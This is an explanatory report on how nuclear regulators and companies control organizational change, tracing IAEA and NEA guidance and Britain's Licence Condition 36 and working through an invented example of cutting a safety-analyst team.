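INSAG-18 sets out issues for regulators to review when a licensee proposes a change to its organization or management. A review at that stage is more useful than a later one. By the time of the British Energy audit, some of the specialists the inspectors were concerned about had already left.

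INSAG could advise regulators to examine a proposal, but it could not give them the power to stop one. In a country whose law gives the regulator no authority over a company's structure, an inspector who finds a proposal inadequate may have to rely on persuasion or more general licensing powers. In 2004 the NEA, whose members are governments, addressed both the management and the regulation of such changes in *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations*.

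### From advice to safety standard

Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, told its conference in 2001 that the agency's founders had meant it to verify safety as well as the peaceful use of nuclear material, but that the idea was not pursued.

The IAEA publishes safety standards at three levels. Safety Fundamentals set out principles. Safety Requirements use the word "shall", and Safety Guides use "should", meaning that an organization ought to take the recommended measure or an equivalent one. Member states can choose whether to adopt the standards, including the "shall" statements, but the standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. INSAG reports and TECDOCs are not part of the standards. *Managing Organisational Change* (Pyy, 2019), a set of IAEA slides, sorts the agency's documents on change in the same way and puts INSAG-18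 under "other".

In 2006 the IAEA made organizational change the subject of a Safety Requirement, in a document on management systems called GS-R-3. *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (IAEA, 2014), or NG-T-1.1, reproduces the two relevant paragraphs. An organization must evaluate its organizational changes, classify them by their importance to safety and justify each one. It must then plan, control, communicate, monitor, track and record the implementation "to ensure that safety is not compromised". Requiring justification for every change goes a little further than INSAG-13, which had asked companies to assess the effects.

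A supporting Safety Guide added that no reduction in safety is acceptable, even for a short time, "without appropriate justification and approval". This would allow a temporary reduction if somebody approved it, so much depends on who that person is and whether they are also responsible for the savings. INSAG-13 was stricter, at least in its wording, since it asked for transitional arrangements that were "fully secure".

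In 2016, the IAEA replaced GS-R-3 with *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2), which is in force in 2026. It puts more weight on leadership and on how technical, human and organizational factors affect one another. Under GSR Part 2, an organization's management system must identify changes that could significantly affect safety, including organizational changes and the cumulative effects of minor ones, and ensure that they are properly analysed.

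The reference to minor changes matters because a company that reviewed only its large restructurings could lose expertise through many individual departures, as British Energy did. The IAEA meant its advice in NG-T-1.1 for changes of every size, but it also wrote that organizational change typically refers to changes across a whole organization, as opposed to small ones such as adding a new person.

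The guides have been slower to change than the requirements. The IAEA's *The Management System for Nuclear Installations* (GS-G-3.5, 2009) was written to support GS-R-3, which GSR Part 2 has since replaced, but a draft of a new general guide by the IAEA (2025) still referred operators of nuclear installations to GS-G-3.5. A more recent guide for power plants, the IAEA's *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants*, refers to GSR Part 2.

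NG-T-1.1 replaced TECDOC-1226 and widened the scope from power companies to all nuclear facilities. It is a technical report in a separate series of practical publications. The agency drew on workshops in which companies exchanged experience, and on experts from nine countries. Most of the report predates the Fukushima accident of 2011. It is based on GS-R-3, so its references to requirements have been out of date since 2016.

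| Document | Year | Standing | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSAG-13 | 1999 | Advice from an expert panel | No legal force |
| TECDOC-1226 | 2001 | Practical advice | Replaced by NG-T-1.1 |
| NEA report on competition | 2001 | Advice, mainly for regulators | No legal force |
| INSAG-18 | 2003 | Advice from an expert panel | No legal force |
| GS-R-3 | 2006 | Safety standard ("shall") | Replaced by GSR Part 2 |
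| GS-G-3.5 | 2009 | Safety standard ("should") | Still cited in the 2025 draft guide |
| NG-T-1.1 | 2014 | Practical advice | Based on the replaced GS-R-3 |
| GSR Part 2 | 2016 | Safety standard ("shall") | In force, binding where a state adopts it |

### How far the comparison with engineering holds

This guidance has repeatedly compared organizational change with engineering change since 1999. In NG-T-1.1 the IAEA wrote that an organizational change can sometimes have consequences as serious as a failure of engineering control, though fewer people recognized this.

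The comparison with plant modifications gave companies a procedure to copy. A company that already graded its modifications could grade reorganizations too, so that losing a team of reactor physicists would get more scrutiny than a new reporting line in the accounts department. It also had experience of independent review and formal approval. Written records also let an auditor compare what managers promised with what they did, which is how British inspectors found unfinished enablers at Nuclear Electric.

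But no calculation shows that six engineers are enough, whereas an engineer can calculate how much water a replacement pump must deliver and test the pump before relying on it. INSAG-13 asks for "a suitable level" of competent staff, which is a matter of judgement. The saving from a smaller team is easy to calculate, so a board may be comparing an exact sum of money with a risk nobody can quantify. Even the saving may be less certain than it looks. In an annex to NG-T-1.1, the IAEA warned that managers can easily mistake economies of scale on paper for actual results, and that delays in communication are hard to see when managers look only at costs.

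Grading is harder for the same reason. An engineer grading a change to a pump can check the safety case to see what would happen if the pump failed, but a manager grading the loss of a post usually has no such analysis and may also be the person who wants the saving. Independent reviewers can correct a grade that is too low, but only if they understand the work and enough of them remain after job cuts.

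Unlike equipment, people also react to a plan. Specialists may leave as soon as they hear about a reorganization, including those the company meant to keep. Pyy gives a rule of thumb that two out of three organizational changes fail. Even if that is only roughly right, a reviewer should not assume that the company will end up with the structure it planned. This supports INSAG's advice to review a change again when it departs from the plan.

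NG-T-1.1 gives a good deal of advice on overcoming resistance to change. It recommends explaining the change, training people and asking for their suggestions, but its list of possible tactics also includes threats and giving opponents a role in order to neutralize them. It lists letting people think the change is optional as a common reason for failure. This is ordinary management advice, but it carries a risk in a nuclear company. A specialist who objects to losing a colleague may be worried about job security, or may be right that nobody will be left to check the calculations. A manager who sees the objection only as resistance will not find out which. INSAG-13 is more helpful on this point because it treats involving staff as a way to discover problems.

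Delay is probably the most serious difficulty. NG-T-1.1 gives one to three years for the first cycle of a full programme of change, and the effects on safety can take longer to appear. The IAEA explained this with the psychologist James Reason's model, in which weaknesses can stay hidden in an organization for a long time and an accident happens only when failures line up across every layer of defence, like holes in slices of cheese.

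Suppose that ten faults a year put a plant's defences to the test, and that each of four independent layers fails one time in ten. The expected number of accidents a year is

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If a staff cut doubles the failure rate of two layers, the number becomes

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004

The risk is now four times as high, but the plant still has about a 98 percent chance of running for five years without an accident, compared with 99.5 percent before. Its managers could easily conclude that the cut had done no harm. These figures are invented, and they assume that the layers fail independently, which is optimistic if the same overworked department maintains several of them.

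At a well-built plant, management can decline for some time before the effects show. INSAG-13 describes a regulator's 1997 evaluation of an unnamed plant where management and leadership had become generally ineffective. The evaluators thought that the plant's robust design, its relative newness and the short duration of the decline had done much to prevent serious equipment damage or a worse event. A company that sees no harm in the first year after a reorganization therefore has little evidence that the new structure is adequate. The reorganization may also be harder to undo than a change of equipment, because specialists who have retired may not return.

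Engineering change control also starts from an analysed and approved design. An existing organization may never have been reviewed this way, and it may have faults of its own. INSAG thought a reorganization could improve safety by shortening lines of communication and clarifying accountability, and the IAEA likewise wrote in NG-T-1.1 that a successful change could enhance safety. A review that takes too long may keep the plant in a worse structure than the proposed one. NG-T-1.1 does not tell companies when to reorganize and when not to.

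## The change-control procedure, step by step

A board that accepts the advice in INSAG-18 still needs a procedure for its managers to follow. In its 2004 paper on organizational change, the NEA divided this procedure into six elements: a baseline, a statement of the proposed change, a grade, an assessment, a programme for carrying out the change, and a later review. Craig Reiersen of the British inspectorate was the main author, but the paper presents the shared view of specialists from across the NEA's member countries. The IAEA gave more detailed instructions in NG-T-1.1, which updated the practical advice in its TECDOC-1226.

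British companies still use a procedure of this kind. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does the work of the inspectorate that audited British Energy, and *Organisational change* (ONR, 2024) describes what its inspectors should expect to find.

An invented proposal shows how the steps fit together. A nuclear company employs ten safety analysts, who do the calculations behind its safety case. A round of periodic safety reviews is about to end, and the head of engineering wants to release three of the analysts.

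### Baseline

The company first records its current organization. The NEA described this baseline as the company's statement of how it ensures that nuclear safety is managed, and it is the starting point for judging later changes. ONR expects the baseline to include every post that could affect safety, directly or indirectly, even if the effect would take years to appear. Managers identify the posts and the skills each one needs, and a suitably qualified person keeps the record up to date.

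The baseline should also show where the company depends on one person. An organization chart for the invented company would show ten analysts before the change and seven after it. A baseline that records each analyst's field would also show which fields have only one analyst.

| Field | Qualified analysts now | If the three leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fault analysis | 4 | 3 |
| Cooling of the fuel | 3 | 2 |
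| Structural integrity | 3 | 3 |
| Criticality | 2 | 1 |
| Fire | 2 | 1 |

The first column adds up to 14 because four analysts are qualified in two fields. One of the people due to leave covers both fault analysis and criticality. The team would lose 30 percent of its people but half of its cover in criticality and fire.

A baseline is of little use if the company just lists its current staff and declares them sufficient. The NEA suggested using performance indicators to test whether they are. If the baseline assumes that ten analysts can keep the safety case up to date, a growing backlog of updates is evidence that they cannot. ONR also treats long absences and long-standing vacancies as reasons to question a baseline's assumptions.

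Another mistake is to record only the smallest workable team. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide written by British companies, recommends describing a fully capable organization, "not just the minimum required for safe operation". A team at the minimum drops below it as soon as someone falls ill, and managers may be tempted to cut staff to a published minimum.

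### Proposal

The person who wants the change, usually a manager, writes the proposal. According to the NEA, it should explain what the change involves, why the company wants it and what it should achieve. It should also name who will manage the change, who will assess the justification and who will approve it. The IAEA's longer list includes the starting point and intended end point, the risks, a way of measuring progress, an outline plan, a date for the later review and one named person accountable for the change.

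The IAEA wants even the title to describe the true nature of the change. A reviewer would know what to look for from "Release of three of ten safety analysts", but not from "Engineering efficiency programme", which could mean almost anything. The head of engineering should also explain why the workload is expected to fall and which tasks will stop.

A proposal can be complete and still leave out the best option. The IAEA suggested considering several end points and several ways of reaching them, and for larger changes ONR expects companies to justify their choice. If the invented company's proposal describes only releasing three analysts, reviewers can only approve or reject that plan. The company could instead release two, wait until the reviews are finished, or move one analyst to another team to keep the skill.

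ONR also applies the procedure to the board and the executive team, because a change in their membership or knowledge can significantly affect safety. The procedure covers finance, personnel and purchasing departments too, where their work affects safety. If a company plans redundancies, ONR expects it to say so before the legal period for consulting staff begins.

### Grading

Grading determines how much scrutiny a proposal receives. The company can start with a quick check. NG-T-1.1 lists posts that may affect safety, such as reactor operators, maintenance workers, technical support and emergency staff. The manager notes whether the change affects any of these posts, and whether it would cut posts or people or significantly alter anyone's duties. If so, the change needs a more detailed assessment. If it has little or no effect on safety, the NEA would let the company stop there, as long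 as it records the decision.

Companies grade a reorganization the same way they grade a change of equipment, by the harm it could do if it were, in the NEA's words, "inadequately conceived or executed". Grading by purpose would give almost every change the lowest grade, including the ones that later went wrong, because nobody proposes a reorganization to weaken safety.

For similar reasons, ONR tells companies to ignore any planned precautions when they grade a change. The head of engineering might argue that losing three analysts is a minor change because two colleagues will first train in criticality and fire. A minor grade would bring only a light review, and perhaps nobody would properly check whether two people could learn the work in time, even though the grade depended on it.

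British Energy's procedure of December 2000 had four grades: A*, A, B and C. It gave downgrading the head of safety as a hypothetical example of an A* change. Such a change might save very little money and not require anyone to leave the company, but a head of safety who no longer reports to the top may find it harder to stop a popular plan. The IAEA's NG-T-1.1 likewise listed the loss of direct, independent safety reporting among changes that can seem trivial and still do serious damage.

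The British industry later agreed on a common set of grades. The table uses the version in the 2010 edition of the Safety Directors Forum's guide, which the IAEA reproduced. The last column shows what ONR expected in 2024 for its own similar grades, Categories 1 to 4.

| Grade | Typical change | Who assesses it | Who approves it | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, major | Large-scale staff cuts or outsourcing in a significant safety function | Independent assessor; a safety committee endorses it | Director or board member | Must agree before the change starts |
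| B, significant | Wide-ranging transfer of responsibilities | Independent assessor; a committee reviews it | Director of the function | Receives the proposal at least 20 working days ahead and can require its own agreement |
| C, minor | Change within a department that has safety duties | Independent assessor, a committee, and the line manager or change coordinator | Sponsoring manager | Can inspect the company's register of changes and ask to review one |
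| D, insignificant | Change with little or no effect on safety | Line manager or change coordinator; an independent person checks the grade, sometimes afterwards | Line manager | Same as for C |

The head of engineering proposes grade C because the change affects one team in one department. The independent assessor asks what would happen if the workload did not fall and the training failed. The company would have one person able to check criticality calculations and one able to check fire calculations, both overworked, and an error in the safety case might go unnoticed for years. The assessor therefore raises the grade to B. Cutting three posts is hardly a large-scale change in a company with thousands of staff, but if the choice between A and B were close, ONR would expect the company to choose A.

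A grade can also be too high. The IAEA warned that grading errors may cause a company to spend too much effort on small changes and bring the procedure into disrepute. Managers who have to write a long justification for a minor change may look for ways around the procedure.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

A manager can get a lower grade for a large change by dividing it into several small ones. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells companies to prevent it. Suppose the head of engineering makes three separate proposals, each to release one analyst from a team that starts with ten. Because the company updates the baseline after each release, the proposals show cuts of one in ten, one in nine and one in eight, and none shows the total cut of 30 percent.

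A company may still have good reasons to divide up a large reorganization. Different managers may understand different parts of it, and smaller steps are easier to stop. In such cases ONR recommends an overarching proposal that describes the whole change, assesses the combined risk and identifies problems between the parts, such as one manager relying on a team that another is about to move. It doesn't authorize anything by itself. Each part still needs its own proposal and grade, and the grade has to take the combined risk into account.

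If the invented company were also reducing its number of reactor physicists and fire engineers, the three analysts would belong in an overarching proposal. The team would have fewer colleagues to turn to for help, and the change as a whole might well warrant an A grading.

This rule misses small changes that nobody planned together. One department may lose a post in the spring, another may take on extra duties in the autumn, and a third may leave a vacancy open. ONR therefore expects companies to regularly review all their recent changes together. In NG-T-1.1, the IAEA suggested that a nuclear safety committee could do this. The committee should compare the present organization with how it was several years earlier, because the latest baseline already includes every cut so far.

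### Assessment and approval

In the assessment, the company works out what could go wrong and what it will do about it. The NEA illustrated the method with outsourcing. The company first identifies which outsourced tasks affect safety. It then asks how a badly planned or executed change could harm those tasks, for example if the company loses its ability to act as an intelligent customer. Finally, it states how it will counter each risk.

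The proposer makes the first assessment, and people who did not write the proposal then review it. The IAEA wanted the reviewers to have expertise in nuclear safety, radiological protection, human resources, human factors, industrial relations and operations. At least one of them must understand the safety case, because it may depend on a certain number of staff or a particular reporting line in ways that are easy to miss.

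ONR doubts that a company can adequately assess many changes without consulting the people affected, who often know things about how they do their work that nobody else knows. At the invented company, one of the analysts due to leave may be the person who answers the control room's questions at weekends, though no job description mentions it.

The fire and criticality specialists provide a simple measure of the risk. If each person is away on 15 percent of working days for holidays, illness or training, and their absences are independent, then over 220 working days a field has nobody available on about

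220 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 5 days with two specialists

220 × 0.15 = 33 days with one specialist

The company then sets enablers to make harm less likely and countermeasures to limit the damage if the change goes wrong. The IAEA asks for at least one enabler per risk, and each enabler should be specific, measurable and achievable by a set date.

| Risk | Enabler | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The workload does not fall | Recorded work, including unpaid hours, fits the smaller team before each release | Postpone further releases and defer work that does not affect safety |
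| One person is left in fire or criticality | A second analyst qualifies before the specialist leaves | Extend the specialist's employment |
| Knowledge of old calculations is lost | The successor completes a full analysis under the specialist's supervision | Call the specialist back under a contract signed before departure |

The last enabler is a form of shadow working, in which two people do one job for a time. The successor first watches the specialist, then does the work while the specialist checks it. This is more demanding than a handover file or a week of briefings, because the successor has to make decisions and the specialist can see which ones are wrong. For several months, the company also pays two people for one person's output. A manager who needs the savings this year will be tempted to shorten the overlap, much as Nuclear Electric's managers substituted a promise of training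 for a trained replacement.

Countermeasures can be less workable than they look in a plan. The IAEA acknowledged, for example, that returning to the old structure may not be practical. A contract signed in advance makes it easier to call a specialist back, if the specialist keeps up the skill and does not take a full-time job elsewhere.

The independent assessor checks that the company has identified the right risks and that the enablers deal with them. Under the IAEA's model, the assessor then recommends approval, perhaps with conditions, but someone else normally decides. At the invented company, the safety committee reviews this grade B proposal and the director of the function approves it. The company also sends it to ONR four weeks before the planned start.

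The assessment can fail if everyone checks only the listed risks. A reviewer may agree that each enabler matches a risk but not notice that two enablers depend on the same overworked person. At the invented company, the fire specialist is supposed to train a successor and finish the last periodic review. The IAEA asked companies to explain how they would manage enablers that depend on one another, so the head of engineering has to postpone the training or find someone else to finish the review.

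### Carrying out the change

Even after approval, the three analysts may have to leave in stages. The NEA asked companies to identify which parts of a change they must finish before starting the next. ONR recommends hold points where the risks justify them. At a hold point, the company stops until a named person confirms that the conditions for continuing have been met.

The invented company has a release about every six months. It wants the team to keep 10 percent of its time free for unexpected work, so nine analysts can take on 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 person-years of planned work a year. Before each release, the company compares the recorded workload with what the smaller team could do.

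| Release | Analysts left | Planned work they can do | Recorded work, at an annual rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, cooling specialist | 9 | 8.1 | 8.0 | Go ahead |
| Second, fire specialist | 8 | 7.2 | 7.0 | Go ahead once the successor is qualified |
| Third, fault and criticality specialist | 7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | Stop |

The workload has fallen, but by less than the head of engineering expected. The company therefore stops cutting at eight analysts and saves two salaries instead of three. It keeps its second criticality specialist and, with the newly qualified analyst, has two people who can do fire analysis.

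The company cannot stop if it has already promised all three people a leaving date, as British Energy did with its staff. Making the offer conditional on the enablers avoids that problem but leaves the employee uncertain.

The company needs indicators that respond to this particular change. Late or incorrect deliveries of spare parts might be an early sign of a weakened stores department, which the number of reactor trips, or automatic shutdowns, will not reveal. The NEA warned that general indicators may not be sensitive enough and suggested tracking longer working hours, maintenance that has to be redone, and how much reviewers comment on safety cases. A reactor can run at full power for months while nobody updates its safety case, and the IAEA specifically advised against using a plant's capability factor, which measures how much of its possible output it could deliver.

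For the analysts, the company chooses three indicators and sets a level for each at which it must act.

| Indicator | Before the change | Level that requires action |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked beyond contract, including unpaid hours | 4% | 10% for two months running |
| Overdue updates to the safety case | 3 | 6 |
| Average time to answer a technical question from a station | 5 days | 10 days |

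The IAEA wanted companies to start measuring before a change and continue after it ends, because otherwise they would have nothing to compare the results with. Companies also need to interpret the figures with care. More comments from reviewers could mean that the analysts' work has become worse, while fewer could mean either that it has improved or that the reviewers no longer have time to read it.

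The manager accountable for completing the change should not be the only person who can stop it. The IAEA advised leaders in NG-T-1.1 to create a sense of urgency and use early successes to maintain momentum. That may help a reorganization succeed, but it also makes it harder to announce that the third release is cancelled. ONR expects the board or executive to oversee changes in its top two categories and to step in if they go badly.

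A delay can also make the original assessment out of date. If the company approves the change in January but does not start until the following winter, other teams may have changed by then. ONR expects the company to confirm that everything in the proposal still holds before going ahead, and to approve the proposal again if necessary.

### Later review

After the change, the company reviews it. According to the NEA, the review should establish whether the change met its objectives, whether the company identified and managed the risks properly, and whether anything unexpected happened. The IAEA suggested holding the review six months, twelve months or longer after the change had nominally ended, and putting it under a senior person who could challenge the managers involved. That person's report can lead to further action or even to reversing the change.

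At the invented company, a director from another department carries out the review twelve months after the second release. The director checks that every enabler is complete and interviews the eight remaining analysts. Extra hours have stayed below 10 percent, but the analysts now take an average of nine days to answer a station, almost twice as long as before and just short of the level that requires action. The director asks for another review in six months. The company changes the baseline to eight analysts and records why it stopped there.

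A review done too soon will mostly find that people have moved to their new posts. The IAEA warned that changes can fail when leaders declare them complete too early, while people are still working in the old way. Even a review after two years may miss the slower effects, and the NEA noted that these can be hard to separate from the effects of later changes.

### Resignations and other unplanned losses

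The procedure depends on someone proposing a change, so it works only for planned changes, which the NEA said its principles were for. A company needs other arrangements to keep safety work going when people resign or go on strike. If it then decides to change its structure or the staff and skills it requires, it should use the procedure.

Unplanned losses are common enough to matter. If each of the eight remaining analysts has an 8 percent chance of resigning in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will go is

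1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49

The invented company took more than a year to decide that it needed more than seven analysts, yet it has almost an even chance of being down to seven within another year. The baseline is more useful here than the change procedure because it shows in advance which resignations would leave a field with one specialist or none. The company could then train a third person in criticality before it needs one.

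A manager can also turn a resignation into a staff cut by not replacing the person. ONR does not normally require a change proposal when one person replaces another in the same post. But if the post stays empty for long, the company should use the procedure to assess the risk. A temporary arrangement to cover the work should have a fixed duration, with a plan for ending it or making it permanent. It is hard to tell when a slow search for a replacement has become a decision not to hire one. A fixed limit of, say, three months would at least force someone to decide.

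### Morale

In 2004 the NEA considered morale and motivation central to managing organizational change, but said reliable methods for assessing safety culture were only starting to develop. It advised regulators to use the methods available and to check that companies were trying to sustain morale. The IAEA's NG-T-1.1 suggested anonymous surveys for larger changes. A survey can show that staff are unhappy, but it cannot measure how much less carefully they are checking calculations.

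The procedure may even make morale worse. For more than a year, the invented company's analysts know that three jobs may go, and they have to record their hours honestly while the company uses those records to decide who can leave. They have a reason to overstate their work if they want to stay, or understate it if they want the severance payment. The IAEA warned that poor morale can lead people to leave, and that if enough do, the company faces a significant unplanned change on top of the planned one.

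Faster decisions would reduce the uncertainty, which is why the NEA asked regulators to give companies clear and early feedback. But the company needs six months of recorded work as evidence, and it cannot collect that any faster. Some analysts will therefore still have to wait to find out whether they have a job, although the company can tell them early how it will decide, which fields it must keep and when each decision is due.

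### Grades that rest on the proposer's judgement

The person proposing a change usually suggests its initial grade. An independent assessor then challenges that grade, but starts from a description written by someone who wants the change. If the head of engineering doesn't know that an analyst answers the control room's weekend questions, the assessor may not find out either. Under the British industry's 2010 grades, a line manager could approve a grade D change and have the grade checked later. This is sensible for an insignificant change, but if the grade is wrong, a specialist may have left by the time the check finds the mistake.

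Some companies limit this discretion with fixed rules. The IAEA's NG-T-1.1 describes how the Slovak utility Slovenské elektrárne sorts changes into five grades. A change that reduces the number of employees cannot go into the lowest grade. This rule is crude, since it also covers the loss of posts that have nothing to do with safety, but it is easy to check, and a manager cannot avoid it by arguing that a change is harmless.

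ONR expects companies to assume that every post and every change could affect safety unless they can show otherwise. Its inspectors can sample the register of changes to check whether the grades are reasonable. But a manager who decides that something is not an organizational change may never enter it in the register, and an inspector who looks only there will miss it. Interviews with staff, like those in the British Energy audit, are more likely to uncover it.

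## Britain's licence condition and the power to halt a reorganization

British nuclear companies' licences require them to follow a procedure for organizational change. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate added Licence Condition 36 to all site licences in August 1999, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The condition took full effect in April 2000, about three months after the audit of British Energy came out.

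British Energy already had its own procedure, but its managers had relaxed it when the workload failed to fall. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, told a parliamentary committee that the pressure extended well beyond one company. British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned company that ran the Sellafield site in north-west England, had also been under pressure to cut staff and layers of management. It had split itself and the site into several businesses, which made management more complex. The inspectorate had written to the company to raise concerns.

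Williams saw no significant difference between the public and private sectors in this respect. British Energy questioned the inspectors more and mentioned what City of London investors would say, but he did not yet regard this as a significant challenge. He said the pressure on the industry in general was economic.

The regulator could add the condition without new legislation. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 lets it attach any conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* states that breaching a condition is an offence under the Act.

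### The six clauses

The condition is now titled "Organisational capability". Nuclear Engineering International's account of the original mentions only a duty to control changes, but the version in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) begins with a broader duty. ONR's April 2026 guide for inspectors, *LC 36*, has the same wording.

Clause 1 requires the licensee to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. It applies even when the company has not decided to change anything. If three specialists resign and nobody replaces them, an inspector can object to the shortage without having to show that the company reorganized.

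Clause 2 deals with reorganizations and changes in resources that could affect safety. The licensee must have "adequate arrangements" for controlling them, and must follow those arrangements in practice. The clause applies "without prejudice" to clause 1, so a company that follows these arrangements but ends up with too few engineers has still not met its obligations.

Clauses 3 and 4 let ONR require the company to submit any part of the procedure for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the company cannot change it without ONR's approval. If Nuclear Electric's rule on trained replacements had been part of a procedure approved under these clauses, the company would have needed the regulator's approval to weaken it.

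Clause 5 requires the procedure to classify changes by their safety significance. The company must document why a proposed change is safe and, where appropriate, send the documents to ONR. The clause does not specify the number of classes or what a good justification contains, so companies and inspectors rely heavily on guidance. Because the clause requires the company to justify the change, ONR does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

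Under clause 6, if ONR directs a licensee to stop a change to its structure or resources, the licensee must stop and may not resume without ONR's consent. The handbook gives ONR almost the same power over dismantling a plant. The direction and the consent must be in writing, and ONR may later revise or withdraw them.

The clause sets no test that ONR must meet before it acts. In its guide to organizational change, ONR says it may use the power if it is concerned that a change has been badly conceived or executed, but expects to do so rarely. After halting a change, it would discuss the problem with the company and consent to the change, amended if necessary, once it was satisfied. A halt cannot bring back specialists who have already left, so the power is much more useful early in a reorganization than late.

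### Agreement before a change begins

ONR has more influence before a change starts. It expects companies to obtain its agreement for the most serious changes (Category 1) and to give at least 20 working days' notice of Category 2 changes. Companies write these rules into their own procedures with ONR's agreement. The rules are not in the licence condition, so ONR calls the resulting powers "derived" powers, as distinct from the primary powers that the condition contains.

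ONR acknowledges that derived powers are administrative arrangements and "have no formal legal basis". They are probably stronger than that suggests. A company that went ahead with a Category 1 change without the agreement its own procedure required would breach clause 2 by failing to implement its arrangements. ONR could also use its power to halt the change.

For a change that needs agreement, ONR's specialists assess the proposal and write a report. If they are satisfied, ONR issues a formal document that permits the change. If ONR decides not to review a Category 2 change, it should say so in writing and record its reasons, and the company may start early.

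### What inspectors look for in 2026

ONR has separate guides on inspecting the condition, on organizational change and on the nuclear baseline. In the newest, the inspection guide of April 2026, ONR tells inspectors that the condition covers the whole licensee, including its headquarters and technical centres. The British Energy inspectors found most of the problems at technical centres.

Inspectors interview people from the board to the workforce. They assess whether directors would be willing to delay a programme if the organization could not cope and had no suitable fallback. They also check that people can realistically do the jobs assigned to them, since ONR does not regard a filled post as sufficient evidence that they can.

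Inspectors watch for indirect signs that a company is short of money, such as unfunded safety improvements, vacancies that stay open and late maintenance. These signs can have other causes, including a national shortage of qualified people, and inspectors should check for those first. They do not normally examine a company's finances, but in rare cases ONR may hire financial experts to help it decide on enforcement.

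The baseline guide, ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), describes the baseline as "a formal expression of the people safety case". Like the safety case for a reactor, it needs evidence, and it has to allow for leave, training and illness. If people are available for 80 percent of their working time, a team with enough work for ten people needs

10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 people

An absence of more than four weeks calls for a formal risk assessment. The same person should not both carry out an activity and oversee it.

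The baseline guide is less strict about contractors than the British Energy inspectors were. It allows "embedded" contractors, who train and work under the licensee's arrangements, to count towards the licensee's core safety capability and even to act as its intelligent customer. The licensee must show which baseline roles contractors hold and justify the balance between contractors and employees. One reason to allow this is that an experienced contractor may know a plant better than a new employee does, but the licensee risks losing that knowledge if the contract ends.

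In its 2024 guide, ONR tells inspectors to treat a company's arrangements as sufficient for compliance if they are consistent with the industry's own guide, from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum. Companies therefore know in advance what inspectors will accept, but they also help write the standard inspectors judge them by. ONR has some influence over the industry guide because it belongs to the working group that maintains it.

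### Recent inspections and enforcement

ONR rates most inspections green (no formal action), amber (ONR will seek improvement) or red (ONR will demand improvement), according to its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's Annual Report on Great Britain's Nuclear Industry* (2019). The inspections described here led to ratings, advice and, in one case, an enforcement letter, all milder than a formal halt.

The enforcement letter concerned building B241 at Sellafield. Sellafield Ltd, the licensee, was generally unable to show that it understood or controlled the building's management and operations, or that the people working there were suitably qualified and experienced. ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) records that the inspector found significant shortfalls and gave amber ratings for training, the use of qualified staff and organizational capability. ONR then sent the letter and opened a formal regulatory issue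 to track the improvements. These failings were in the day-to-day running of a building, so a condition limited to reorganizations might not have covered them.

The company running the Dounreay site in Scotland introduced a new structure on 1 April 2024 under a programme called Fit For the Future, and inspectors arrived about six weeks later. According to ONR's *Dounreay* (2024), the company had a steering board and a transition team. Its leaders understood and supported the change, but supervisors and operators were less certain about it. Some parts of the organization had less developed plans than others, and key posts in the new structure were vacant.

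The inspectors decided it was too early to give a rating. They offered advice, recommended quarterly meetings and proposed to assess the company's internal checks in about a year. Letting the change continue may have been safer than halting it, which would have left staff between two structures. But ONR was monitoring a change already in progress, and some of the best opportunities to alter it had passed.

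Other inspectors were more satisfied in November 2025, when they reviewed preparations to dismantle Hinkley Point B, a former British Energy station, and transfer its licence. ONR's *Hinkley Point B* (2026) gives a green rating and reports that the site had a realistic baseline, managed its organizational weaknesses and had a sound system for tracking the actions in its change proposals.

Several of Sellafield's amber ratings concern Condition 36. In 2023 an inspector described "rudimentary observance" of the company's own arrangements in one part of the business (ONR, 2023). In July 2025, inspectors examined whether the site had enough people for a long or very severe emergency, and whether it had plans to replace people in key roles. They rated both its emergency arrangements and its organizational capability amber (ONR, *Sellafield*, 2025). A year-long inspection of preparations for retrieving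 old waste ended in March 2026 with green ratings for three other conditions and amber for Condition 36 (ONR, *Sellafield site*, 2026).

Sellafield is publicly owned and does not sell electricity in a competitive market, so these ratings fit Williams's view that public ownership does not prevent such problems. They are weaker evidence that Sellafield is worse than other sites, because it is unusually hazardous and ONR gives it extra attention.

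### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government is trying to make nuclear regulation faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed the system for the government, criticized excessive bureaucracy and "a culture of risk aversion irrespective of cost" across the sector in its interim report. In a March 2026 statement on the UK Parliament website, the government accepted that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". It has committed to all 47 recommendations in the taskforce's final review, including a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation that would make regulatory decisions.

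None of this had changed the text of Condition 36 by April 2026, and 39 Essex Chambers still counted 36 standard conditions on every site licence that August. But the reforms could affect how inspectors use the condition. ONR is revising the safety assessment principles that underlie its guides, and expects to publish the final version in December 2026. It is also working with the government on a plan for a more proportionate approach to risk. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the date for fully implementing the new methods. If the new methods lead inspectors to accept more risk before they intervene, companies may find it easier to reorganize even if the licence stays the same.

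### Who answers for an approved change

Condition 36 is in tension with the principle that the licensee is responsible for safety. Suppose a company sends ONR a plan to merge two engineering departments, ONR agrees, and a year later nobody can explain part of the safety case. The company might argue that ONR examined the plan and found nothing wrong. Even before ONR decides, managers may put more effort into getting the plan approved than into deciding for themselves whether it is safe. INSAG had a similar worry when it advised regulators against running an operator's safety management.

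Approval also takes time. If a reorganization would clarify who is responsible for maintenance, the confusion continues during the review. Staff who may lose their jobs also have to wait longer. The inspectors may know much more about reactors than about how to organize a company.

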